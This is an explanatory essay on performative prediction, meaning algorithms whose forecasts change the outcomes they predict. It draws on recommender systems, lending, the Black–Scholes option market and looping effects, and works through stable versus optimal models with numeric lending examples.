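# Algorithms that change what they predict, and the aims of those who run them

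## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A predictive algorithm is a computer program that uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or which video a viewer will click. Banks, hospitals, police forces, landlords, shops and social media companies act on these estimates, and their actions can change the outcome that the program estimated. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on this effect, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call it performativity, which they define as the causal influence of a prediction on its target, the outcome the program was built to forecast. A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it and acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if that makes the outcome less likely.

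One of their examples is a video site. Suppose the site has thousands of videos it could offer a particular viewer, and room on the screen for about ten. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The software scores each video by the chance that this viewer will like it and click.
2. The site puts the video with the highest score in first place.
3. The viewer, who sees that video before any other, clicks on it, and the site logs the click.
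4. Engineers feed the log back into the software, and the scores of similar videos go up.

The problem arises between steps 2 and 3. The viewer may have clicked the video because it was at the top of the page, or might have found and clicked it even at the bottom. The log entry is the same in both cases, so software that learns from the log will treat an effect of the site's own ranking as evidence of the viewer's taste. To tell the two apart, the site would have to know the counterfactual outcome, meaning what the viewer would have done if nobody had made the prediction or acted on it.

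Engineers have known for years that an item's ranking can affect how many clicks it gets. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking system for one of the world's largest video platforms and warn that a user may have watched a video simply because it ranked high. Zinkevich warns in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, that whichever app is placed first will get more clicks, and engineers will come to believe it was the more attractive app all along. He recommends recording each item's position in the training data so that the software can attribute part of the click to the position. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Celikik (2024) found that when the online retailer Zalando made a correction of this kind, attention spread more evenly across its products, so some of the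 popular items had owed part of their popularity to where Zalando placed them.

Traffic forecasts tend to go wrong in the opposite direction. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers who believe the forecast switch to that route and make the traffic heavier. The service can detect this error by counting cars. The video site has no similar check, because it records every click that its ranking caused as a correct prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a predictor can pass even very demanding statistical tests by pushing outcomes towards its own forecasts, so that an observer of the data would take it for "just a great predictor".

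Self-negating predictions can be what everyone wants. A school uses an early-warning system to find pupils who are likely to drop out, so that somebody will help them. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that such a system ought to make self-negating prophecies if it works.

### Training, deployment and retraining

Engineers build a predictive program from training data, a large set of past cases with known outcomes. Each case pairs some facts, such as what a viewer watched last week, with what happened next, such as whether the viewer clicked. The engineers then run a fitting procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its estimates come close to the recorded outcomes. The resulting program is called a model. Deployment means using the model on new cases, and retraining means repeating the fitting procedure on data that have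 come in since.

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that deploying a model does not change the world, so retraining simply keeps the model up to date. When deployment does change the world, retraining can close a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data engineers next use to train or judge it.

The cycle is very fast on YouTube. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a system that YouTube and Google DeepMind built by adapting a language model to pick candidate videos from a stock of billions. In its training data, the "ground-truth" answer is the video the user clicked, and a reward formula that the engineers wrote by hand determines which clicks are likely to be included. The engineers keep tuning the model on roughly 250 million new examples a day.

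He and colleagues also compared the new model with the one YouTube had been using. They counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each model showed people. The new model's count was 2.6 times the old one's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts, YouTube's short clips. Changing the model therefore changed which videos viewers could click on, and so changed the data for the next round of training. In a live experiment, they added the new model's picks to the existing pool of videos for one group and the same number of extra picks from the old model for another. The rate at which people clicked on recommendations was 0.76% higher with the new model's picks for long videos and almost 5% higher for Shorts.

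The experiment had a control group, so it is good evidence that the choice of model changes what people do, but it doesn't show why they clicked more. The new model may have been better at finding videos that people already wanted, or it may have changed what they wanted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

### Three ways the loop closes

*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) defines feedback as people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithm without further work by engineers. Such feedback can arise in at least three ways, all of which can occur in bank lending.

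A bank's response to a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose its model gives an applicant a high risk of default, and the bank grants the loan but charges more interest to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and notes that the influence becomes a loop only if the bank reuses the result, for instance by adding the default to its training data. The next model will then rate similar applicants as risky partly because the bank charged this one more interest. Research on fairness in algorithms has rarely covered this mechanism. Pagan and colleagues sorted 24 papers by the kinds of loop they discussed, and listed only one under changed outcomes. A later version of the survey, in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), covers 27 papers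 and lists three.

A bank's predictions can also affect the data it later trains on without changing how borrowers behave, because the bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. Similarly, employers learn about the skills of only the candidates they hire, and police record crime where they patrol. When a bank wrongly approves a loan, its records show the default, but when it wrongly refuses one, they don't show that the applicant would have repaid, so retraining on those records won't correct the mistake.

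Zinkevich describes a way around this problem for spam filters. The operator lets a random 1% of all email through unfiltered and trains on what happens to it, which gives the engineers clean data. A filter that used to stop 75% of spam will still stop at least 74%. The same method would be more expensive for a bank, which would have to lend to some people it expects to default.

A related gap in the data appears when people stop using a system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using them, the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for non-native speakers. The researchers also simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in a certain item. Users who weren't recommended the item left, and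 newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. After 10,000 rounds, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 people to 89. Because the researchers built the departures into the simulation, it shows how such a decline could happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

Finally, people may change their behaviour to suit the system. A loan applicant who knows how credit scoring works can open several lines of credit to look more reliable, without becoming any better able to repay. School-leavers can study for the entrance exam. Pagan and colleagues distinguish effort that makes a student better prepared from effort that only raises the score, though they concede that the two are often hard to separate. The difference matters to the bank or college because real improvement changes the outcome, whereas gaming makes the score a worse predictor of it. Zinkevich expects that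 once people work out which signals a site uses to recognise a good post, they will game the system by adjusting their posts to have them.

A feedback loop can also correct errors. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, but users' clicks gradually corrected the estimate.

### Morgenstern and Merton

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. In the 1920s many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought they were wasting their time. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), devoted a chapter to the effects and uses of forecasts. He argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that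 influences the outcome it predicted. For example, if a respected institute announces that prices will jump in the autumn, merchants will stock up at once and prices will jump in the summer. By contrast, an astronomer's forecast does not affect what it predicts. Morgenstern concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone.

Morgenstern's premise has held up much better than his conclusion, which was too strong. A forecast that affects its target may miss it, but it may also come true because of that effect. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved that under fairly mild conditions there is always some forecast that remains correct after publication.

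In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton examines predictions that make themselves come true. In his invented example, a false rumour spreads in 1932 that the Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the withdrawals ruin it, making the rumour true by the end of the week. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no influence on its orbit. He mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that prevents itself from coming true, only in a footnote.

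Merton was bothered by how convincing the result looks afterwards. The prophet, he writes, "will cite the actual course of events as proof", and so the error continues. His main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists of the time kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of other jobs, many of those workers then took the only work on offer, from employers whose staff were on strike. To show that the exclusion came first, Merton reports that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since let Black workers in. He gives no figures, so this isn't a strong test by modern standards, but it is the right kind because it is based on what happened when people stopped acting on the prediction.

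Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, argues that the concept should also require that at least some of the people involved fail to see their own part in making the belief true. Merton's depositors thought they were escaping a failing bank, but their withdrawals made it fail. Such ignorance is harder to assume with algorithms. An engineer who has read Zinkevich's guide, for example, knows that putting an item first brings it clicks.

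### Who runs the system, who uses it and whom it predicts

Unlike the rumour about Merton's bank, an algorithm has someone in charge of it. This operator is the company, owner or public body that decides what the system optimises and how to use it. The customer buys or uses the service and relies on its output. The person predicted is whoever the forecast is about. On a video site, the viewer is both the customer and the person predicted, but when a landlord buys software to assess tenants, the landlord is the customer and the tenant is the person predicted.

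An algorithm's operator, its customers and the people whose behaviour it predicts can have sharply different interests. Matias and Wright give the example of Uber, whose algorithms, they write, put the company's profits and riders' convenience first by nudging drivers to take fewer breaks and accept worse-paid work. The software has to predict how drivers will respond to the next offer, and what suits riders comes partly at drivers' expense. Riders don't always do well either, and Matias and Wright point to evidence that people who live in non-white neighbourhoods pay higher fares.

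One claim about predictive algorithms is that acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to forecast. Another is that operators can choose how the outcome changes. The second claim is much stronger, because an operator might change people's behaviour without knowing much about the direction of the change.

YouTube's history gives the second claim some initial support. The company's post *On YouTube's recommendation system* reports that recommendations drive more viewing on the site than searches or channel subscriptions do. The system used to rely heavily on clicks, until the company noticed that people were clicking on videos with misleading titles and then giving up on them. In 2012 it added watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time as "valued"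 only if the video got four or five.

The people who run an algorithm choose its objective. Zinkevich tells engineers that there is often no "true" objective, and that they should begin with something simple that they can measure. YouTube's switch to a different measure cut its views by a fifth, and the company stood by the decision after seeing the effect. Its stated reason was that viewers would get more value from the site. That may well be right, but a drop in views can't confirm it, and an operator with some other aim could have changed the measure just as easily.

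## The view that algorithms make the facts they report

When YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as its measure of a successful recommendation, it also changed what people watched. Some sociologists and philosophers would regard this as typical. In their view, an organisation that acts on a measurement helps to produce the thing it measures, so a predictive system does not measure a world that would be the same without it.

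The argument comes from the study of economics. Michel Callon, a French sociologist, wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". The philosopher J. L. Austin had coined the word "performative" for sentences that do something instead of describing something, such as "I apologise". Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, sees a risk of counting too much as performance. Markets consist of people trading, so unlike Halley's comet they depend on human action, and in that sense people "perform" every social practice.

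MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, makes the idea more precise by separating three grades of performativity, each of which includes the one after it:

- Generic performativity means that people in the market use an economic model.
- Effective performativity means that their use of it makes a difference to what happens there.
- Barnesian performativity, which he names after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that their use of it makes the market more like the model.

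He also allows for the reverse of the last grade, counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the market less like the model. These two ideas are close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy and its opposite, but Merton was writing about false beliefs. A model built into software or office routine can have effects even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it.

An observer can establish the first grade by looking, but establishing the second requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model. MacKenzie warns against assuming the result of that comparison. The US government used game theory to design its radio spectrum auctions, for example, but two historians of economics have suggested that the auctions would have turned out much the same without it.

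### Option prices in Chicago

The best-known case for the third grade concerns share options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a given date. If the share ends up worth more than the fixed price, the option is worth the difference; otherwise it is worthless. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) published a model of what a call option should cost.

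Their model relies on a trader being able to copy an option using shares and borrowed money. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and that borrowing overnight is free. An option to buy the share for $100 tomorrow will pay $10 in the first case and nothing in the second. A trader who borrows $45 and buys half a share for $50 will also have either $10 or nothing after repaying the loan. The copy costs $5 of the trader's own money, so the option should cost $5 too, or somebody could make a riskless profit from the difference. In the full model, the trader repeats this step continuously, adjusting the holding throughout.

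The only input to the model that is hard to observe is the share's volatility, or how much its price moves around. Traders can therefore run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce it, which they call the implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, according to the model all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their fixed price.

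The model fitted badly at first. MacKenzie and Bamford report in *Counterperformativity* that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, call options sold for 30–40% more than the model's values. One of the first traders to use the model rang Scholes in a panic and told him it was a joke. By 1976–78 the fit was good by the standards of social science. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* that the fit improved because markets changed in ways that made the model's assumptions more accurate and because traders used the model to find mispriced options, not because the theory had described a price pattern that already existed.

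Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share whose implied volatilities differed, then buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Such trades push the two volatilities together, and the main early test of the model, by the economist Mark Rubinstein, checked whether they were equal. The model also assumes that traders can borrow freely, which US rules prevented. MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003) describes how option dealers were later allowed to finance their share holdings entirely with borrowed money, provided the holdings stayed close to the ratio the model recommended.

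The good fit ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. In the years before the crash, many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a technique, based on the model, that limits losses by selling more as prices fall. On the day of the crash, the index futures that portfolio insurers mostly traded fell 29%. Under the model's assumptions about share prices, the probability of such a fall was about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. Ever since, implied volatility has varied with an option's fixed price, contrary to the model. If the insurers' selling deepened the crash, using the model helped to make it false, though MacKenzie thinks it is impossible to determine how much their selling contributed.

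MacKenzie considers whether the model was simply right and traders took a few years to learn it. His best evidence against this is that prices moved away from the model in 1987 and stayed away. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, concludes instead from the crash that the model never became self-fulfilling, because the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. I think the two views conflict less than they appear to, since option prices can match a formula for a decade while the formula's assumptions about share prices are false.

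Old trading records raise a more serious difficulty for this view. Chambers and Saleuddin (2019), in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, studied 135 options on copper and tin that John Maynard Keynes traded between 1921 and 1931. The prices differed from the Black–Scholes–Merton model's values by 15% on average, against about 12% in modern markets. Dealers' prices were therefore about as close to the model as modern prices are, half a century before anyone published it. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, also conclude from Johannesburg records of 1908–22 that investors had an intuitive grasp of option pricing, although the errors there were larger.

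However, all of Keynes's options had a fixed price equal to the market price on the day of the trade, so we can't tell from them whether implied volatility was the same across different fixed prices. That is the pattern MacKenzie and Bamford think the model most likely produced. They are more cautious about attributing the general fall in option prices after 1973 to the model, because the new exchange also brought more competition. The model probably evened out the prices of options on the same share, but the case that it set their overall level is weak.

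### People who respond to their labels

People who learn how experts have classified them can change as a result, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect.

Hacking's example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, large numbers of personalities had become part of the standard description, and therapists were trying to draw out more. Clinics, conferences and television talk shows spread the idea. In 1991 Hacking visited a bar for people with split personalities, although he had written confidently in 1986 that they would never have their own bars as gay people did.

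Hacking describes what the psychiatrists had created as a way to be a person. In 1955 nobody experienced themselves, or dealt with their family and employers, as a multiple personality, and by 1985 some people did. He prefers this to saying that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, because both believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can accept it. Believers think that doctors missed the earlier cases, and sceptics think that the later ones weren't real.

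The extent of the looping effect is less clear. Tsou (2025) objects that biological kinds support stable inferences, and that looping is a poor test for telling the human sciences from the natural ones. Algorithms raise a further problem, because people often never see their scores. A borrower can't come to identify with a risk category she has never heard of, though the bank can still change her life by charging her more.

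### Ground truth and the thirteen theses

Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months with AI teams as a scholar and technician, explains in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* that a team must build a "ground truth" before it deploys a system. This dataset pairs inputs with the outputs the algorithm should produce. In the standard method, people label the outputs, and engineers build the algorithm using some of the labels and test it on the rest. The algorithm's accuracy is therefore its agreement with labels the team had already settled on. If YouTube's engineers had used the videos that viewers gave five stars, rather than the ones they clicked, as the right answers, the same recommendations could have had a different accuracy.

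Jaton calls such datasets "limited and arbitrary", but "arbitrary" is too strong for many of them. A hospital's engineers choose whether to predict deaths or lengths of stay, but that choice doesn't determine which patients die. Building a dataset also doesn't change the world, which happens only when somebody acts on the algorithm's output.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, apply the sociologists' ideas to machine learning in thirteen theses. They call performativity "the fundamental condition of all applied ML" and hold that every deployed system reaches at least MacKenzie's second grade. When a prosecutor's office ranks its cases by score, for instance, the scores affect which witnesses its staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so how strong each case becomes. When clinics predict which HIV patients will drop out of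 care, they contact those patients, and the results enter the records that engineers use to train the next model.

They therefore argue that an organisation should judge a model by comparing its effects with those of the practice it replaced. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. They reject comparisons with a world without the model because nobody can observe that world after deployment. But nobody can observe the old practice after it ends either, unless the organisation keeps using it for some cases.

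The word "all" also needs qualifying. De Unánue and Sobrino exclude uses such as predicting protein structures and classifying stars, where the output doesn't affect the thing predicted, and limit their theses to decisions that affect people and institutions. Even there, officials may ignore a score, and the system is then performative only in the weakest sense. De Unánue and Sobrino argue for a framework and do not measure how often deployed systems change outcomes. They acknowledge that case studies would have to supply the evidence.

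### Is there still a fact to discover?

The strong form of this view is that there is no independent fact for an algorithm to get right or wrong. The moderate form is that there is a fact about what would have happened without the prediction, but the recorded data no longer show it.

The strong claim is true of some things. If an absolute monarch declares Robin Hood an outlaw, then he is one, and the monarch can't be mistaken. Money is money because people treat it as money. MacKenzie takes both examples from Barnes, and Hacking's account of a new way to be a person is similar. An applicant likewise belongs to a bank's "high-risk" group because the bank's model put her there. But the label also implies that she is less likely to repay, and that can be wrong.

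Option prices support only the moderate claim. MacKenzie asks what would have happened if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct value. Even if everyone had adopted it, option buyers would have kept losing money and other traders would have exploited the error, so the formula wouldn't have lasted. MacKenzie and Bamford agree with their critics that a model can't create a market by decree, and describe what they study as causal effects, which are difficult to prove. There is a fact about what Chicago's prices would have been without the model, but the exchange's records don't show it. The same is true of the prosecutor's cases and the HIV patients.

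Many targets, such as a patient's death or a borrower's missed payments, are also real events, whatever caused them. Jaton's point applies to the definition of a default, because a lender must decide how late a payment has to be to count as one, but the model doesn't settle whether the money arrived. The strong claim is therefore false for targets like these, but the moderate claim is unaffected because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

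The banking crisis of 2007–08 shows how a real event can still depend on a model. Rating agencies let banks download their software for rating securities built from mortgages and other debts. Banks used it to find the highest-yielding loans that would still earn a good rating, which in practice meant the riskiest. Securities built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to less creditworthy borrowers, defaulted at around a hundred times the rate that one agency's model had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the assumptions had been defensible until banks exploited them. But house prices also fell, so the number of defaults alone can't show how many resulted from the banks' use of the software.

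The choice between the two claims affects whether anyone can be held responsible. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that predictions that steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others create new duties for developers, regulators and the organisations that deploy them. They think researchers on algorithmic fairness have concentrated on bias and discrimination and largely neglected these duties. Their argument fits the moderate claim much better than the strong one, because a borrower who defaulted at a high interest rate can blame the bank's forecast only if there is a fact about whether she would have repaid at a lower rate.

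## The view that feedback can be modelled and corrected

If there is a fact about whether a borrower would have repaid at a lower interest rate, a bank can try to estimate it, as it estimates other things about her. Many computer scientists who study performativity start from this idea. They treat the effect of a prediction on its target as a regular relationship between the algorithm an operator deploys and what happens next, and they look for methods that account for it.

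### A forecast that comes true after publication

The first results of this kind date from 1954 and were a reply to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished private forecasts from public ones. A private forecast can't change the outcome because nobody acts on it, but a public one can. Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind. All three wanted to know whether a forecaster could allow for the effect of a public forecast and still be right.

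They proved that at least one forecast will always come true if the outcome responds continuously, meaning that it never jumps when the forecast changes very slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof for a forecast that is a single percentage. It uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the outcome for each forecast, starting on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ending on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

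Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank makes a single forecast, *t*, of the share of a group of similar applicants who will default, and charges them all more interest the higher the forecast is. If it forecasts no defaults, it charges its lowest interest rate, and 20% of them default. Higher interest rates cause more defaults, and the share who default is 0.2 + 0.5*t*. This line rises from 20% at the left edge of the square to 70% at the right, and crosses the diagonal at 40%. If the bank forecasts that 40% will default, it will charge an interest rate at which 40% do.

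The theorem doesn't give the bank a way to find the right forecast without already knowing how borrowers respond, and it doesn't imply that the bank should want to make that forecast.

Continuity can also fail in practice, because organisations often act only when a score reaches a threshold. For example, a school might help only those pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%. If every pupil would stay with help and drop out without it, a forecast below 50% leads to all of them leaving and a forecast of 50% or more leads to none leaving, so no single forecast can come true.

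Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing forecasts at random. The school could give half its pupils, picked by lot, a risk of 50% and the other half a risk of 49.9%. Half of all the pupils would then drop out, almost exactly as forecast. Perdomo also gives a procedure that finds such forecasts from data without knowing in advance how people will respond. In many cases it is about as efficient as ordinary machine learning. This is an impressive solution to Morgenstern's problem, but at the imaginary school it would mean refusing help to half the pupils to make the forecasts accurate.

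### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Its forecasts differ from person to person and come from a model with many adjustable numbers. The paper's main device is the distribution map, a rule that determines which data will arise once a given model is deployed. In the lending example, the model is just the number *t*, and the map is the formula 0.2 + 0.5*t*.

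A map's sensitivity is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure this movement with the "earth mover's distance", which treats two sets of data as heaps of earth and is the work it would take to turn one heap into the other. For default rates, this is the difference between them. The lending example has a sensitivity of 0.5, because raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the default rate by five.

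Engineers usually judge a model by its risk, meaning its average error on a fixed set of data. When the data depend on the model, they also have to specify which model was in use when the data arose. Let Risk(*t*, *D*(*s*)) stand for the average error of model *t* on the data that arise when the bank has deployed model *s*. A model's performative risk is Risk(*t*, *D*(*t*)), its error on the data that it brings about itself. There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

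- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining gives the same model back.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the operator could deploy.

The two can be compared in the lending example by counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and measuring the error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast that best fits any set of records is then the default rate in those records. A bank that starts with a forecast of zero sees 20% of borrowers default, so it retrains and forecasts 20%. It then charges more, 30% of borrowers default, and it retrains again.

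| Forecast deployed | Default rate that follows | Average error after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.23 |
| 35% | 37.5% | 0.235 |
| 40% (the limit) | 40% | 0.24 |

The forecasts approach 40%, the stable point, where the forecast equals the share of borrowers who default and the bank has no reason to change it. Yet the average error has risen with every round. It equals 0.20 + 0.1*t*, so the optimal forecast is zero, where the bank began. That forecast is wrong about one borrower in five, but any other forecast would have a higher average error once deployed.

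A bank at the stable point couldn't discover this by testing other forecasts on its records. 40% of the borrowers in those records defaulted, so a forecast of zero has an error of 0.40, far worse than the current forecast's 0.24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the operator sees no evidence against the model.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the sensitivity of the distribution map is less than γ/β. Both γ and β describe how the operator measures error. If we plot the error of every possible model on a fixed set of data, γ (strong convexity) is the least that the curve bends upwards around its lowest point. β (smoothness) limits how much the slope of the curve can change when the data change. For the squared error in the lending example, both are 2,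 so retraining converges if the sensitivity is below 1.

To see why, imagine two banks in identical towns whose forecasts are ten percentage points apart.

1. Each bank deploys its forecast. Because the sensitivity is 0.5, their default rates differ by five points.
2. Each bank plots its error curve from its own records. Smoothness means that the slopes of the two curves differ by at most β times the difference in the data.
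3. Each bank moves to the lowest point of its curve. Because the curves bend upwards by at least γ, the lowest points are no further apart than the difference in slope divided by γ.

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two banks' forecasts by at most the sensitivity times β/γ. Here that factor is one half, so the forecasts are now five points apart. If one of the banks is already at the stable point, it stays there, and the other halves its distance from that point with every round. That is why the forecasts in the table are 40, 20, 10 and then 5 points from the limit.

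Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. For example, the distribution map would be too sensitive if drivers reacted so strongly to a traffic forecast that the chance of a jam was 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 20% would lead to jams on 80% of days, the retrained forecast of 80% would lead to jams on 20%, and the forecasts would keep alternating. A forecast of 50% would come true, as the 1954 theorem guarantees, but retraining would never reach it.

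Without strong convexity, even a tiny effect on the data can prevent convergence. In the paper's example, the error curve is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end. A slight change in the data tilts the line the other way, and the best model jumps to the opposite end. If the error measure isn't smooth, a small change in the data can change the slope abruptly, which again moves the best model far from where it was.

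These conditions are demanding. The error curve of a neural network, the kind of model that runs most large recommendation systems, generally isn't bowl-shaped when plotted against the network's internal numbers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes later work that relaxes the conditions. One group defined sensitivity by changes in a model's predictions instead of its internal numbers, which makes the convexity condition much easier for a neural network to meet. Others showed that retraining can still reach an approximately stable model without convexity. Engineers also don't have to refit a model completely every time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar theorem for retraining that moves the model one small step towards a better fit in each round, though it requires a lower sensitivity.

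A second theorem in their paper limits how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. The limit is proportional to the sensitivity, so if people hardly react to a model, an operator who keeps retraining will end up close to the optimum. If interest rates had only a tenth of the effect on defaults that they have in the lending example, the stable forecast would be about 21% and the optimal one about 19%, a difference few banks would care about. With the original numbers, the theorem allows a distance of up to 50 percentage points, and the actual distance is 40. Retraining therefore works well when feedback is weak but can work badly when it is strong.

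### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's performative risk into two parts. If *s* is the model now in use and *t* is a possible replacement, then

Risk(*t*, *D*(*t*)) = Risk(*t*, *D*(*s*)) + [Risk(*t*, *D*(*t*)) − Risk(*t*, *D*(*s*))].

The first term on the right is the new model's error on existing data, which an operator can reduce by learning. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on the data, which an operator can reduce by steering. The equation is true for any numbers, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it shows that an operator can improve its results in two ways.

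In the first retraining in the lending example, the engineers consider only the learning term. On the existing records, in which 20% of borrowers defaulted, a forecast of 20% has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the old forecast of zero, so they expect an improvement. But the new forecast raises interest rates and defaults, which adds 0.06 and brings the error after deployment to 0.22. The opposite happens if the bank later moves from the stable point back to a forecast of zero. The learning term rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but the steering term subtracts 0.20, so the final error is 0.20.

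Steering can lower the error because some populations are easier to predict than others. When half of all borrowers default, even a forecaster who knows the exact rate will often be wrong about individuals, but when nearly all repay or nearly all default, the forecaster can be wrong much less often. An operator that wants only to reduce its error therefore has a reason to make people's behaviour more uniform, whether that means more repayment or more default. How far it can do this depends on its performative power, the largest average change it can cause in a population by changing its algorithm.

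In the lending example, steering towards a lower error happens to help the borrowers. Under the accurate forecast of 40%, 400 out of every 1,000 borrowers default, compared with 200 under the inaccurate forecast of zero, so the more accurate forecast does more harm. But if the default rate were 0.4 + 0.6*t*, the stable and optimal forecasts would both be 100%. Every borrower would default, the model would never make a mistake, and testing would not reveal a problem. If the bank instead forecast zero and charged its lowest interest rate, 60% of borrowers would repay.

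An example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows that an optimal model can also widen the difference between two groups. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would succeed at something if no prediction affected them, and that people do better when the model gives them a higher score. If this effect is moderate, the stable model predicts success rates of 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become 77% and 23%. The optimal model exaggerates the difference but has a lower average error than the stable model, because the exaggeration pushes the groups further apart and makes their members easier to predict.

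The stable model can also be the worst one available. Perdomo's 2025 paper describes an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. If the forecaster alternates at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the event happens half the time and the forecasts appear to match the outcomes perfectly. But they are no more informative than a coin toss, and their average error is 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a predictor that affects outcomes isn't necessarily good just because its forecasts match them.

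In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a dispute over whether an operator should try to remove a model's influence or make use of it. They use a distinction taken from Khosrowi. On the "mitigation view", modellers should work out how people will respond to a prediction and adjust the model to counteract the effect. On the "appraisal view", the effect may be good, and modellers should take its value into account. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. Mitigation may throw away benefits, such as keeping pupils at school by picking them out for help, while appraisal may let modellers' values influence their forecasts so much that people stop believing the forecasts.

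The mathematics can accommodate both views because the operator can choose what counts as error. For example, a bank could add a penalty for every default to its measure of error, and the optimal model would then balance accuracy against the number of people who default. But no theorem determines how large the penalty should be.

### Looking for the optimum

Retraining leads to stable models, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that these can be far from optimal. An operator that wants an optimal model therefore needs a different method. They identify conditions under which the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so that an algorithm can find the lowest point directly. These conditions concern how people respond as well as the measure of error. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had already shown that a well-behaved measure of error doesn't guarantee a well-behaved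 performative risk.

The basic difficulty is that an operator sees only the data that its deployed models produce. In the lending example, this is easy to overcome. After two rounds, the bank knows that a forecast of zero led to a default rate of 20% and a forecast of 20% led to one of 30%. If it assumes the relationship is linear, it can calculate the default rate for other forecasts, see that its error will keep rising, and return to a forecast of zero.

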